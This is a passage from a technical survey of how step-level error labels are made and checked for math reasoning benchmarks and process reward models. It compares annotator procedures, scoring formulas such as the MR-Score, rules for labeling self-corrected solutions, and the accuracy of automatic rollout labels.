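The human review partly makes up for this. Unlike the PRMBench volunteers, the annotators also judged whether the original solution was correct and logically sound. They checked that the planted error matched its type and fit into the solution, and the team dropped cases that failed. Two researchers later judged 100 of the finished cases independently and agreed on 94%, but they don't report how many they considered valid. The published checks don't cover the list of wrong steps, which comes from GPT-4o.

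Wrong labels matter more in PRMBench-V because its main score counts a case as correct only if the model flags every wrong step and no others. With 2% of labels wrong at random, a perfect model would fail about 17% of nine-step cases. The best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 34% of cases exactly right, even though the prompt described the type of error. It did much better by looser measures, with an average precision of 83% and recall of 72%.

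Some of the failures may come from the labeling rule. Chan and colleagues noticed that models often find the planted error and then flag later steps too. GPT-4o had rewritten those steps to follow from the error, so they would also count as wrong under Uesato and colleagues' rule. But most models had lower recall than precision, so missed errors are probably the bigger problem.

Chan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between a model's benchmark score and its accuracy at choosing the best of 16 solutions. They tested seven models on MMK12, a dataset that supplied 358 of the benchmark's 907 questions. On two datasets that supplied no questions, the four correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.89, and three were not statistically significant.

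## Meta-reasoning benchmarks: annotators who must also explain the error

A *meta-reasoning* benchmark gives a model a problem and a finished solution. The model must judge whether the solution is correct, locate the first error and explain what is wrong with that step. Annotators must also write a reason for every error so that researchers can grade the model's explanations. An auditor can check a label with a written reason much faster than a bare step number. But the two benchmarks with such reasons, MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben, report neither how often annotators agreed nor how many labels reviewers changed, so the quality of their labels is less well documented than that of ProcessBench.

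### How annotators labeled the datasets

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) contains 2,999 solutions to grade-school math problems, of which 1,571 are labeled incorrect. A small math model, MetaMath-7B, generated the solutions. About half of them answer original GSM8K questions, and 222 are short programs. The other 1,359 answer reversed questions, which give the original answer and ask for one of the inputs. For example, if Tom gets X car washes a month at $15 each and pays $720 a year, what is X?

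Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built MR-MATH to test ReasonEval, their family of models that score steps for correctness and usefulness. One part has 159 solutions by two open math models, 83 with a wrong step and 76 without. All 159 reach the right answer, so a model can't use the answer to tell which solutions contain a wrong step. The other part has 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of them with a redundant step.

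*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to seven subjects. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium wrote its 5,975 solutions to multiple-choice exam questions, and 918 of the solutions are in mathematics.

| | MR-GSM8K | MR-MATH (159 solutions) | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | selected by trial, degrees not given | undergraduates with a solid math background | at least a bachelor's degree, hired through a company |
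| Preparation | manual, video, trial labeling | not described | guidelines, training, trial in each subject |
| Initial labelers per solution | two | not given | two |
| Who settled disputes | one of four supervisors | not given | one of 14 quality controllers |
| Later checks | second review of a random half, authors inspected about 10% | not described | second review of everything by other annotators, four senior reviewers inspected 10% |
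| Written reasons | yes | none described | yes |
| Agreement rate | not given | not given | not given |
| Share of labels changed | not given | not given | not given |

Zeng, Liu and colleagues list MR-MATH among the datasets with written explanations of the error, but Xia and colleagues mention only that annotators marked where the first error occurs.

The missing agreement rates matter because disputes were probably common. If the MR-GSM8K annotators were as accurate as the ProcessBench experts were on grade-school solutions with errors, about 87%, at least one of two annotators would misplace the first error in about 24% of the incorrect solutions, or roughly 380. Nearly all of these would go to a supervisor, whose decision might be final. ProcessBench instead required three matching labels.

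In MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben, a program marked a solution incorrect if its final answer differed from the answer key, so annotators had to find an error in it even if the key was wrong or the question ambiguous. MR-GSM8K annotators were asked in their manual to report questions that seemed wrong or incomplete. In MR-Ben, 84% of the math solutions are labeled incorrect, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous problem statements may be part of the reason.

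The instructions also mix two definitions of a wrong step. They describe a negative step as one that makes the correct answer unreachable, which resembles the idea of potential behind Math-Shepherd's labels. But annotators must also mark a solution incorrect if it reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, even though that answer was still reachable after the flawed step. The examples in the MR-GSM8K manual, such as writing 11 × 11 = 133, suggest that annotators were meant to look for ordinary mistakes.

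### Combining the three answers into one score

Both benchmarks use the *MR-Score*:

MR-Score = w₁ · max(0, MCC) + w₂ · A_step + w₃ · A_reason

A_step is the share of incorrect solutions where the model names the recorded first error, the same quantity as A₁ in ProcessBench F1. A_reason is the share where it also gives an acceptable reason. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the model separates correct solutions from incorrect ones:

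MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the model accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The MCC is 1 for perfect judgment and about 0 for guessing.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one that best separated the models. They don't report the weights they chose, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce their published scores.

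For example, take 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. A model accepts 40 of the correct ones and rejects 40 of the incorrect ones, so

MCC = (40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / √(50 · 50 · 50 · 50) = 0.6.

It names the right step in 25 of the incorrect solutions and gives the right reason in 20 of those. Its score is

0.2 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.47.

This formula gives little weight to false alarms, because correct solutions affect only the MCC, which has the smallest weight. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 accepted just 11.3% of the correct solutions in MR-GSM8K but scored 22.9, while Qwen1.5-72B accepted 83.7% and scored 20.9. Under the ProcessBench formula, Phi-3 would score about 17 and Qwen about 31. Comparisons of models across the two benchmarks therefore reflect the formulas as well as the labels.

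### What a written reason adds

The cosine solution from ProcessBench shows why asking annotators to explain the error should help. An annotator who marks step 3 might write that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) fails at 60°, which anyone can quickly check. The hurried labeler who marked step 5 could write only that the answer should be 152. Since that explanation doesn't identify a false step, a reviewer would know to look earlier in the solution.

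A stated reason can also settle a disagreement between a model and a label. One MR-GSM8K solution sets up the equation 112 − 3x = 85 and solves it correctly. GPT-4-Turbo rejected that step and explained that the equation should have been 3x = 112 − 85. The two equations are equivalent, so the mistake is the model's. If the model had answered only "step 4", an auditor would have had to rework the problem to learn that the model was wrong.

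There is good evidence that people and models can name the right step for the wrong reason, at least for models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues had experts read 1,668 explanations from seven models that had located the recorded first error. The experts rejected 626 of the explanations, or 38%. The rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Right step | Right step and reason | Wrong reason given the right step |
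|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 18% |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 | 59% |
| Llama 2 70B, trained for the task | 327 | 99 | 70% |

The trained Llama model locates errors as well as Claude 2, but its explanations suggest that many of its correct answers were lucky. The team trained it on GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4 had planted errors, along with GPT-4's analysis of each one. Experts checked a sample of these training examples and found that over 90% were accurate. In some of the others, GPT-4 had failed to plant a real error. It once rewrote 8/3 as 2 and 2/3, which is the same number, and called that a mistake. A reader would notice this right away from the explanation, but not from a step label alone.

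It is less clear whether the same holds for human annotators. People hired after a trial probably guess less than a 2023 language model does. Neither benchmark paper compares labels from annotators who had to write reasons with labels from those who didn't. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same solutions to two similar groups, asking only one for reasons, and having experts judge both sets of labels.

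Annotators' explanations help catch label errors only if someone reads them. In both benchmarks, a solution went to a first review when two annotators disagreed about whether it was correct or where the first error was. Two annotators who chose the same step for incompatible reasons would not have triggered that review. MR-GSM8K's second review included a check for inconsistent reasons, but it covered only half the questions.

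Explaining the error adds considerable work. Under the MR-GSM8K manual, annotators must describe the faulty reasoning, give the correct version, and mention every reasonable way to view the error, so that another person can quickly compare their explanation with a model's. Neither team reports how long this took or what it cost. A team that asked only for step numbers could presumably have paid for more annotators per solution on the same budget, which is how ProcessBench caught labeling mistakes.

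### Deciding whether two explanations match

Grading an explanation requires a further judgment, which can also be wrong. In one MR-GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them won't come. The solution correctly computes 12 bags, then adds the no-show fraction of 1/4 to get 12.25. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly rejected that addition, but wrongly claimed that the solution should have subtracted the 1/4 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75. A strict grader would reject the whole explanation, though a lenient one might accept the first half.

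Both teams used GPT-4-Turbo as the grader and gave it the annotators' reasons to compare against. On the 1,668 explanations from MR-GSM8K, it agreed with the experts 82% of the time. It accepted 92% of the explanations that the experts had accepted, but also 35% of those they had rejected. Weak models benefit most from this leniency. The grader accepted 139 explanations from the trained Llama model, 40% more than the 99 that the experts accepted, compared with an increase of 8% for GPT-4.

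Zeng, Chen and colleagues point out that the overall scores barely change, with GPT-4 at 0.512 under automatic grading and 0.495 under manual grading. The differences are small partly because the grader grades only explanations attached to the right step, and weak models produce few of those. Similar overall scores are less reassuring for anyone who wants to use GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts to check individual labels.

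For MR-Ben, the researchers judged 100 explanations themselves and agreed with the grader on 92. In mathematics they agreed on 10 of 13, the lowest share of any subject, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be from about 50% to 92%. Some explanations in subjects such as coding and chemistry took the researchers more than ten minutes to check.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues also had three models grade the same explanations. Of the 351 in mathematics, the models accepted 305, 312 and 321. These totals are close, but they don't show whether the models accepted the same explanations, since two graders could each reject 40 with no overlap.

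### Scores since 2024

When the published version of MR-GSM8K came out, OpenAI's o1-preview led with a score of 70.7, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo at 50.5. By February 2025, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had also passed GPT-4-Turbo, with a score of 55.6 reported in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025).

The old results still provide a clue about the labels. OpenAI's o1-mini rejected 95.6% of the incorrect solutions in MR-GSM8K but named the recorded first error in only 67.6%. It also rejected the other 28%, or about 440 solutions, but placed the first error at a different step. The larger o1-preview had almost the same gap. On ProcessBench's grade-school solutions, by contrast, o1-mini scored an F1 of 93.2, which is possible only if it named the recorded step in at least 87% of the solutions with errors.

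Some of the difference surely comes from the questions and solutions themselves. Nearly half of the incorrect MR-GSM8K solutions answer reversed questions, and these solutions average 11 steps. ProcessBench merged short steps and discarded solutions on which experts couldn't agree. If o1-mini did as well on the original MR-GSM8K questions as on ProcessBench, it must have named the recorded step in only about half of the reversed and program solutions. That is possible, but wrong or debatable labels could also explain part of the difference.

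The 440 solutions would make a good audit sample, because each already has a written reason from the annotators and another from the model. An expert could read the two side by side and decide which one describes a real error, and whether that error is the first in the solution. No published check of this kind is known.

### Redundant steps

ReasonEval adds a separate question about whether a correct step is needed. Xia and colleagues trained their models on PRM800K's three labels, so each model gives every step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. They turn these into two scores:

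validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

For example, a model might give the true but useless step cos 568° = cos 928° a probability of 0.3 of being correct and useful, 0.6 of being correct but unnecessary, and 0.1 of being wrong. The step's validity is the sum of the first two probabilities, 0.9, and its redundancy is the second, 0.6. A solution's validity is the lowest validity score among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy score.

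With two scores, a label can be wrong about one and right about the other:

| Labeler and auditor disagree between | Validity error? | Redundancy error? |
|---|---|---|
| positive and neutral | no | yes |
| positive and negative | yes | no |
| neutral and negative | yes | yes |

The same audit can therefore give different error rates. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 steps, changes 60 labels between positive and neutral, and changes 20 between positive and negative. The error rate is 2% for validity, 6% for redundancy, and 8% for the three-way label. The PRM800K labeler who gave a neutral rating to the suggestion to factor both numbers into primes arguably made a redundancy error, but not a validity error.

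Benchmarks also differ on whether redundancy is an error. Under the MR-GSM8K manual, annotators should not mark a step wrong for being unnecessary or repetitive, as long as it does no harm. PRMBench labels such steps wrong in its redundancy category, even though Song and colleagues prompt models to score validity and redundancy separately. The repeated division in the gelato problem would therefore be correct in MR-GSM8K, neutral in PRM800K and wrong in PRMBench.

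Redundancy labels are probably less reliable than validity labels. On MR-MATH, Xia and colleagues measured how well each model ranked wrong steps above correct ones, and redundant steps above useful ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their best result was 92.8 for wrong steps and 72.2 for redundant ones. They suggest that redundant steps are harder to detect because redundancy is ambiguous. That explanation fits the leeway PRM800K labelers had in choosing between positive and neutral. Models trained mainly to get correct answers may also have learned little about efficiency.

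A solution counts as redundant if any of its steps is redundant, so wrongly marking 3% of useful steps as neutral would mislabel about 26% of ten-step solutions with no redundant steps.

Xia and colleagues also used MR-MATH to compare training sets. A Mistral-7B model trained on PRM800K separated flawed solutions from sound ones with an F1 of 78.0, averaged over the two classes, while one trained on Math-Shepherd scored 70.1. They blame the gap on noise in Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. But on the original grade-school questions in MR-GSM8K, the Math-Shepherd model scored higher, 86.0 to 61.8. Math-Shepherd, unlike PRM800K, contains GSM8K problems, so training on similar problems may matter as much as label quality.

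Later work has kept the separate scores and added others. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) judges steps on relevance and coherence as well as correctness, and reports that emphasizing these qualities during problem solving improves a model's accuracy. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still asks models to score validity and redundancy. Its prompt includes a solution that computes 15% of 80 as 120 in step 2 and concludes in step 3 that the answer is 120. The prompt defines a redundant step as one that adds no new information, but its sample answer rates step 3 as fully necessary. An annotator could defend either rating, since step 3 repeats the number from step 2 but also identifies it as the final answer.

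## Labeling long and self-correcting solutions from recent models

Solutions from recent models often contain a mistake that a later step corrects before the final answer. A first-error label marks only the first mistake, so a corrected solution gets the same label as one where that mistake is never corrected. Datasets built for harder or longer solutions also label later steps, but their rules for steps that follow a mistake differ. None of the three main datasets reports how often its annotators agreed.

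First-error labels can leave more steps unlabeled in solutions to harder problems, which tend to be longer and to include more self-correction. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the First Error* that solutions to grade-school problems averaged 6.9 steps and 2.5 terms such as "rethink" or "reconsider", while solutions to problems from AIME, a US competition, averaged 25.8 steps and 12 such terms. If the first mistake in a 26-step solution is in step 5, a first-error label leaves 21 steps unlabeled.

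### One repaired mistake under six rules

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that aren't multiples of 3. This constructed solution gets the right answer:

1. Add up all the numbers from 1 to 100, then subtract the multiples of 3.
2. The multiples of 3 are 3, 6, …, 99, and they sum to 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33).
3. 1 + 2 + … + 33 = 33 × 32 / 2 = 528.
4. So the multiples of 3 sum to 3 × 528 = 1,584.
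5. All the numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050.
6. Wait, the formula is n(n + 1)/2, so the sum in step 3 should be 33 × 34 / 2 = 561.
7. So the multiples of 3 sum to 3 × 561 = 1,683.
8. The answer is 5,050 − 1,683 = 3,367.

Step 3 is wrong, step 4 inherits the error, and step 5 has nothing to do with it. Six rules in use give six different records (1 is correct, 0 is wrong, and a dash means no label):

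| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pass a step only if everything so far is correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail any step that relies on an error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fail every step until a correction or a new approach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge each step's own reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
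| Remove abandoned work, then label | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ProcessBench uses the first rule. The second is the definition from DeepMind's 2022 dataset. Applied literally, it fails even the correct final answer.

Pandit and colleagues use the third rule in Hard2Verify. Their instructions don't mention retractions, but steps 5 to 8 should pass because they don't rely on the false sum.

The fourth rule comes from Yang and colleagues, who call its two halves *error propagation* and *error cessation*. In their main text, they count a later step as wrong only if it builds on the error, so step 5 would not be marked wrong. Under the prompt they gave their LLM judge, which omits that condition, any step is wrong if it contains neither a new idea nor a proper correction. The table follows the prompt, though a judge could interpret the prompt more leniently.

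*SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for rewarding good reasoning, uses the fifth rule, which counts a step as an error only if its own reasoning is invalid. The multiplication in step 4 is therefore not marked as an error. The method also labels *reversions*, where a model needlessly abandons correct reasoning. Step 6 is a useful correction here, but it would have been a reversion if step 3 had been right.

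Wu and colleagues used the last rule. They had a model condense each long solution into its key steps before anyone labeled it, so mistakes that the solution later corrects should not appear in the condensed version.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a prompt that tells a judge to fail a step if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. This rule clearly applies to step 3. It applies less clearly to step 4, because the arithmetic there is valid given step 3, but step 7 replaces the result. The prompt was a response to Monte Carlo labeling, which would probably pass all eight steps because a model that repairs its mistakes can reach the right answer from any step.

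The choice of rule also affects how a PRM ranks solutions. If the PRM scores step 3 at 0.05 and best-of-N ranks solutions by their lowest step score, this solution can't score above 0.05, whether or not the error is later repaired.

Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with repaired errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the first set and 88% of the second correctly. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for a Math-Shepherd model. Yang and colleagues apparently counted repaired solutions as correct, but under the first-error convention, a PRM is right to reject such a solution because of the original error.

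### Hard2Verify: 16 minutes per step

Hard2Verify has very hard problems but probably not much self-correction. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write exam-style solutions in steps. They asked for only the finished solution, which should have kept most abandoned attempts out of the data. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Most of the problems are open-ended, so they often have no short final answer to check.

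Turing, a data company, supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult the official solutions. A response took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The total for 200 responses is 510 hours, which fits the reported "over 500 hours" if the 63 minutes cover all the reviewing. Grading and reviewing together took about 16 minutes per step, whereas PRM800K labelers were supposed to need about 30 seconds to verify a step.

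Each response went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Pandit and colleagues call the reviews independent agreement checks but don't report how many labels the reviewers changed. If reviewers could see the existing labels, their approval is weaker evidence that a label is correct than ProcessBench's three matching votes.

The rule for inherited errors makes labeling mistakes spread. If an annotator wrongly rejects a sound lemma, every later step that uses it is also mislabeled as wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that 158 of the 200 responses contain a wrong step, so the 780 steps labeled wrong average almost five per flawed response. An auditor should therefore expect label errors to cluster within solutions.

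Annotators need a special rule for missing cases, because no step contains the omission. If the overall proof omits a case, they mark its last step as incorrect. If an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result. A model that flags the step where the proof divides into cases will not match the label, even though it has identified the same gap.

The position of the first error was again harder to match than other labels. GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it judged every step but 69.7 when asked to name the first wrong one, with both scores calculated like ProcessBench F1. Taking the first rejected step from its step-by-step verdicts raised the first-error score to 75.7, so the prompt accounts for some of the gap.

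### DeltaBench: sections instead of steps

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which covers the long reasoning that Hard2Verify mostly leaves out. Its 1,236 solutions, 562 of them in mathematics, come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They average about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words).

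Labeling every small step of such a solution would be exhausting, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections that each handle one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per solution. Annotators recorded whether each section contains an error, whether it is useful, whether it tries a new strategy, and whether it reflects on earlier work, and if so, whether that reflection is correct. For each section with an error, they also identified the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it.

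In the constructed solution, GPT-4 might put steps 2 to 4 in one section, step 5 in another and steps 6 to 8 in a third. Annotators would then mark the first section as wrong and the third as a successful reflection. But if one section contained both the mistake and its correction, that section would count as wrong even though it ends with the right sum.

He and colleagues don't state a rule for labeling inherited errors, so two annotators could agree on the original mistake and disagree about every section after it. Such disagreements would affect the scores because models must find all the wrong sections. The best model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8. It correctly identified the first error in 57% of solutions.

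The annotation cost about $15 per solution, or roughly $18,500 in total. Three annotators worked on each solution, two junior reviewers checked it, and five other people made spot checks. The mathematics annotators were 23 people with master's degrees and six with PhDs. The team gave some material to more than one group to measure consistency and required revisions if it was too low, but the paper doesn't give the consistency rate or the threshold.

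DeltaBench also contains fewer successful self-corrections than ordinary model output, because annotators saw only solutions that automatic checks had flagged as probably wrong. He et al. report that about 68% of reflections were useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. That figure would presumably be lower in a random sample.

### Beyond the First Error: a model labels and people check

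Yang and colleagues wanted more training data, so they had OpenAI's o1 label the steps and collected 1.7 million samples.

In one published example, the problem is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the solver divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It uses that number to rank the runners in steps 6 and 7. In step 8 it rechecks the calculation but divides 2.5 by 4, and in step 9 it identifies the mistake. The judge failed steps 5 to 8 and passed everything else. Step 8 is a good test of the rule because it looks like a correction but repeats the error.

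People with bachelor's or graduate degrees checked the judge's verdicts on a separate test set of 800 solutions. They accepted a verdict only if both the score and the reason seemed sound. They accepted 96.3% of o1's verdicts, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The paper doesn't report the number of annotators, their hours or how often they agreed with one another.

The annotators saw o1's verdict and reason before deciding, so 96.3% is the share of its verdicts they approved, and its accuracy may be lower. If o1 judged only 90% of steps correctly, and annotators approved all of those verdicts and 63% of the wrong ones, the approval rate would still be 96.3%. Annotators did reject about a third of GPT-4o's verdicts, but o1's mistakes were probably harder to spot.

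The prompt also has a separate rule for the last step: it passes if the answer matches the reference and fails otherwise. The last label is therefore an outcome label, as in Math-Shepherd. Yang and colleagues also used the last step's score for best-of-N selection, so their best-of-N results provide little evidence about the labels on earlier steps.

They tested whether labels after the first error help. Of two PRMs trained on the same solutions, the one trained on all the labels picked a correct answer from 64 candidates for 79.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the one trained only on labels up to the first error. The second PRM also reached 79.2% when it was trained on more solutions to equalize the number of labels. On AIME, the PRM trained on all the labels beat both alternatives, but only by one or two of 30 problems. Labels after the first error seem to help mainly by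 providing more labels per solution.

### When the solver is stronger than the annotator

Official solutions helped the Hard2Verify annotators follow work that many of them might not have been able to produce. Annotators won't have that help with new problems. A strong model could do part of the labeling, but there is little evidence on how this affects the labels.

Wu and colleagues had a verifier model judge each condensed solution several times, then sent experts the cases where its answers varied most. If four of eight attempts placed the error at step 5 and the rest were scattered, the consistency score was 0.5. The experts gave a verdict, the position of any error and an explanation. This produced more than 40,000 annotated solutions. Mistakes that the verifier makes consistently would rarely reach the experts, so the team also sent them a small share of high-consistency cases.

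Condensing a solution can create errors. Wu and colleagues had people check 50 solutions that their finished verifier had flagged in another dataset. Six of the 50 were correct, and in two of those the summary had introduced a gap that the verifier flagged as a mistake. To save money, the researchers used the summaries that came with the original answers for this test instead of new ones.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* that the solver's own uncertainty could also help human annotators decide where to look. They slightly altered a model's internal representation of the text so far and measured how much the probability of each following token changed. The most sensitive tokens often fell in the steps where the model went wrong. But in tests on solutions with known errors, even the best version of the method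 located the wrong step at most 59% of the time, so annotators who looked only at the flagged places would miss many errors.

For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. Four annotators, paid $27.50 an hour, then evaluated 680 solutions as wholes rather than step by step, and could choose "other" when the list didn't fit. The team used those responses to revise the list.

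I know of no study that measures how much a model's proposals bias people who label steps. The closest evidence is from *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini judged 594,690 steps from PRM800K on its own. It passed 83.1% of them, while the human labelers had passed 91.3%. The gap was about 15 points for both computation and verification steps, and it widened toward the end of a solution. The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so some of the gap could be mistakes that the labelers missed.

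Self-correcting solutions contain many late steps and a lot of verification. Annotators who defer to a model with this bias will probably reject too many correct steps in those places. Murugaboopathy and colleagues described the bias to the model and asked it to judge again, which reduced the overall gap from 7.8 points to 0.9 on a test sample. The model became more lenient but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

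A team could measure how often annotators defer to the model by deliberately moving some of its proposed error locations to the wrong step and counting how many the annotators accept. The team would need solutions whose errors experts had already located without a model's help.

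## Automatic labels measured against human labels

Several teams have run the rollout method on solutions that people had already labeled. On ProcessBench, two completers with 7 and 8 billion parameters misplaced the first error in more than half of the solutions. On steps from PRM800K, one team's hard labels matched the human labels 61% to 67% of the time, and another team's matched 78% to 85% of the time. All these results are below the 86% that Math-Shepherd reported for 160 grade-school steps. Much of the variation seems to come from which steps each team tested.

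### Early and late errors on ProcessBench

Ding and colleagues used four open models as completers: two Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3 and 8 billion). Each model sampled eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions. The predicted first error, t_pred, is the first step from which all eight rollouts fail, and t_true is the first error chosen by the experts. Either position is infinity if no error is found, so early predictions (t_pred < t_true) include false alarms on correct solutions, and late predictions (t_pred > t_true) include errors that the completer never detects.

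The team also measured each completer's *self-confidence* on a problem, which is the share of 16 attempts that reach the right answer when the model is given only the problem. Despite the name, this doesn't measure how sure the model is.

As expected, early positions were concentrated on problems with low self-confidence. The distribution of late positions depended more on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they were concentrated on problems it usually solves, while for Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly.

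Most of the errors that completers located correctly were in solutions to problems they could usually solve (those with high self-confidence). Completers were also more likely to be right on these problems when they found no error. When they put an error in the wrong place on these problems, they were usually close, and more often late than early.

Overall, Ding and colleagues report a noise ratio of 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They don't define the ratio, but it is presumably the share of solutions where t_pred and t_true differ. If so, the labels are barely informative, since a program that never reported an error would have a noise ratio of 65.3% on ProcessBench, where 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions are error-free.

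Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps explain only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 51.8% noise ratio. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions, 15.3% of the total. Even if the model mislabeled all of them, the other 36.5 points would have to come from sound solutions flagged as wrong and from solutions with wrong answers where the model marked the wrong step as the error.

The team's denoising method, SCAN, reduced the ratios to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. It keeps only problems that the completer solves often enough, and it softens the labels of steps just before the predicted error, where a late prediction is most likely to have missed the real error. The label for each of those steps is the success rate after the step divided by the completer's self-confidence, which is its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time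 and two of eight rollouts from the step succeed, the label is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, instead of 1.

Leaving out hard problems removes many early positions but keeps the late positions on problems the completer finds easy. That would explain why Qwen improved less than Llama. Ding and colleagues conclude that a completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem.

Their results also cast some doubt on a finding by Sun and colleagues, who examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the first error tends to come earlier on harder problems. Sun and colleagues used this pattern to choose where to start searching for the error. They probably located the errors with rollouts, which tend to place errors too early on hard problems, so part of the pattern could come from the labeling method.

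### Hard labels on PRM800K steps

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by Bin Xie and colleagues, compares hard labels with human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test data. With seven Qwen2.5 models as completers, label accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. The general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%. The two instruction-tuned math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both scored 66.5%. Agreement with the human labels also stayed poor when the team changed the number of rollouts.

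The paper attributes false positive labels to self-correction. One of its examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose one of eight rollouts from the false claim that 481 is prime corrects the error and answers 40. The claim then gets a hard label of 1, although the rollout reached the right answer only by rejecting it.

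To remove such cases, Xie and colleagues had an LLM judge read every successful rollout and decide whether a later step explicitly corrected the step under test. If so, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step and computed the hard label as usual. In the example, the label changes from 1 to 0. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter general model rose from 61.0% to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge and to 68.2% with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

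The paper also reports F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class of steps, but does not state whether that class is the correct steps or the wrong ones. We can work it out. Accuracy and F1 together determine the share of all steps that belong to the class and have the right label:

share = F1 · (1 − accuracy) / (2 · (1 − F1))

For the 7-billion-parameter general model, this share rises from 21% to 35% after filtering. The filter can only change a label from 1 to 0, so it can't increase the number of correct steps labeled correct. The class must therefore be the wrong steps, although the paper describes the gain as one of precision, which fits the correct steps better. The same calculation for every published result implies that between 45% and 59% of the tested steps were wrong.

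The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 before filtering, assuming that exactly half of the steps were wrong:

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy after filtering (14B judge) | Wrong steps labeled wrong | Correct steps labeled correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 66.9% | 80% | 51% |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 70.6% | 62% | 71% |
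| Math-7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 68.4% | 73% | 56% |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 70.3% | 68% | 65% |
| 7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 71.0% | 42% | 80% |
| 14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 68.4% | 48% | 74% |
| 32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 67.2% | 45% | 81% |

Completers with similar accuracies make quite different mistakes. The three general-purpose models label more than half of the wrong steps as correct. Math-1.5B, which has no instruction tuning, labels most of the wrong steps as wrong but also mislabels about half of the correct ones.

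The filter helped the 7- and 14-billion-parameter general models most, which is consistent with self-correction causing many of their false positives. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected about 14 labels per 100 steps and made about 4 correct labels wrong. In some of those 4 cases, the judge may have mistaken ordinary checking for a correction. After filtering, about three in ten labels still disagreed with the human labels.

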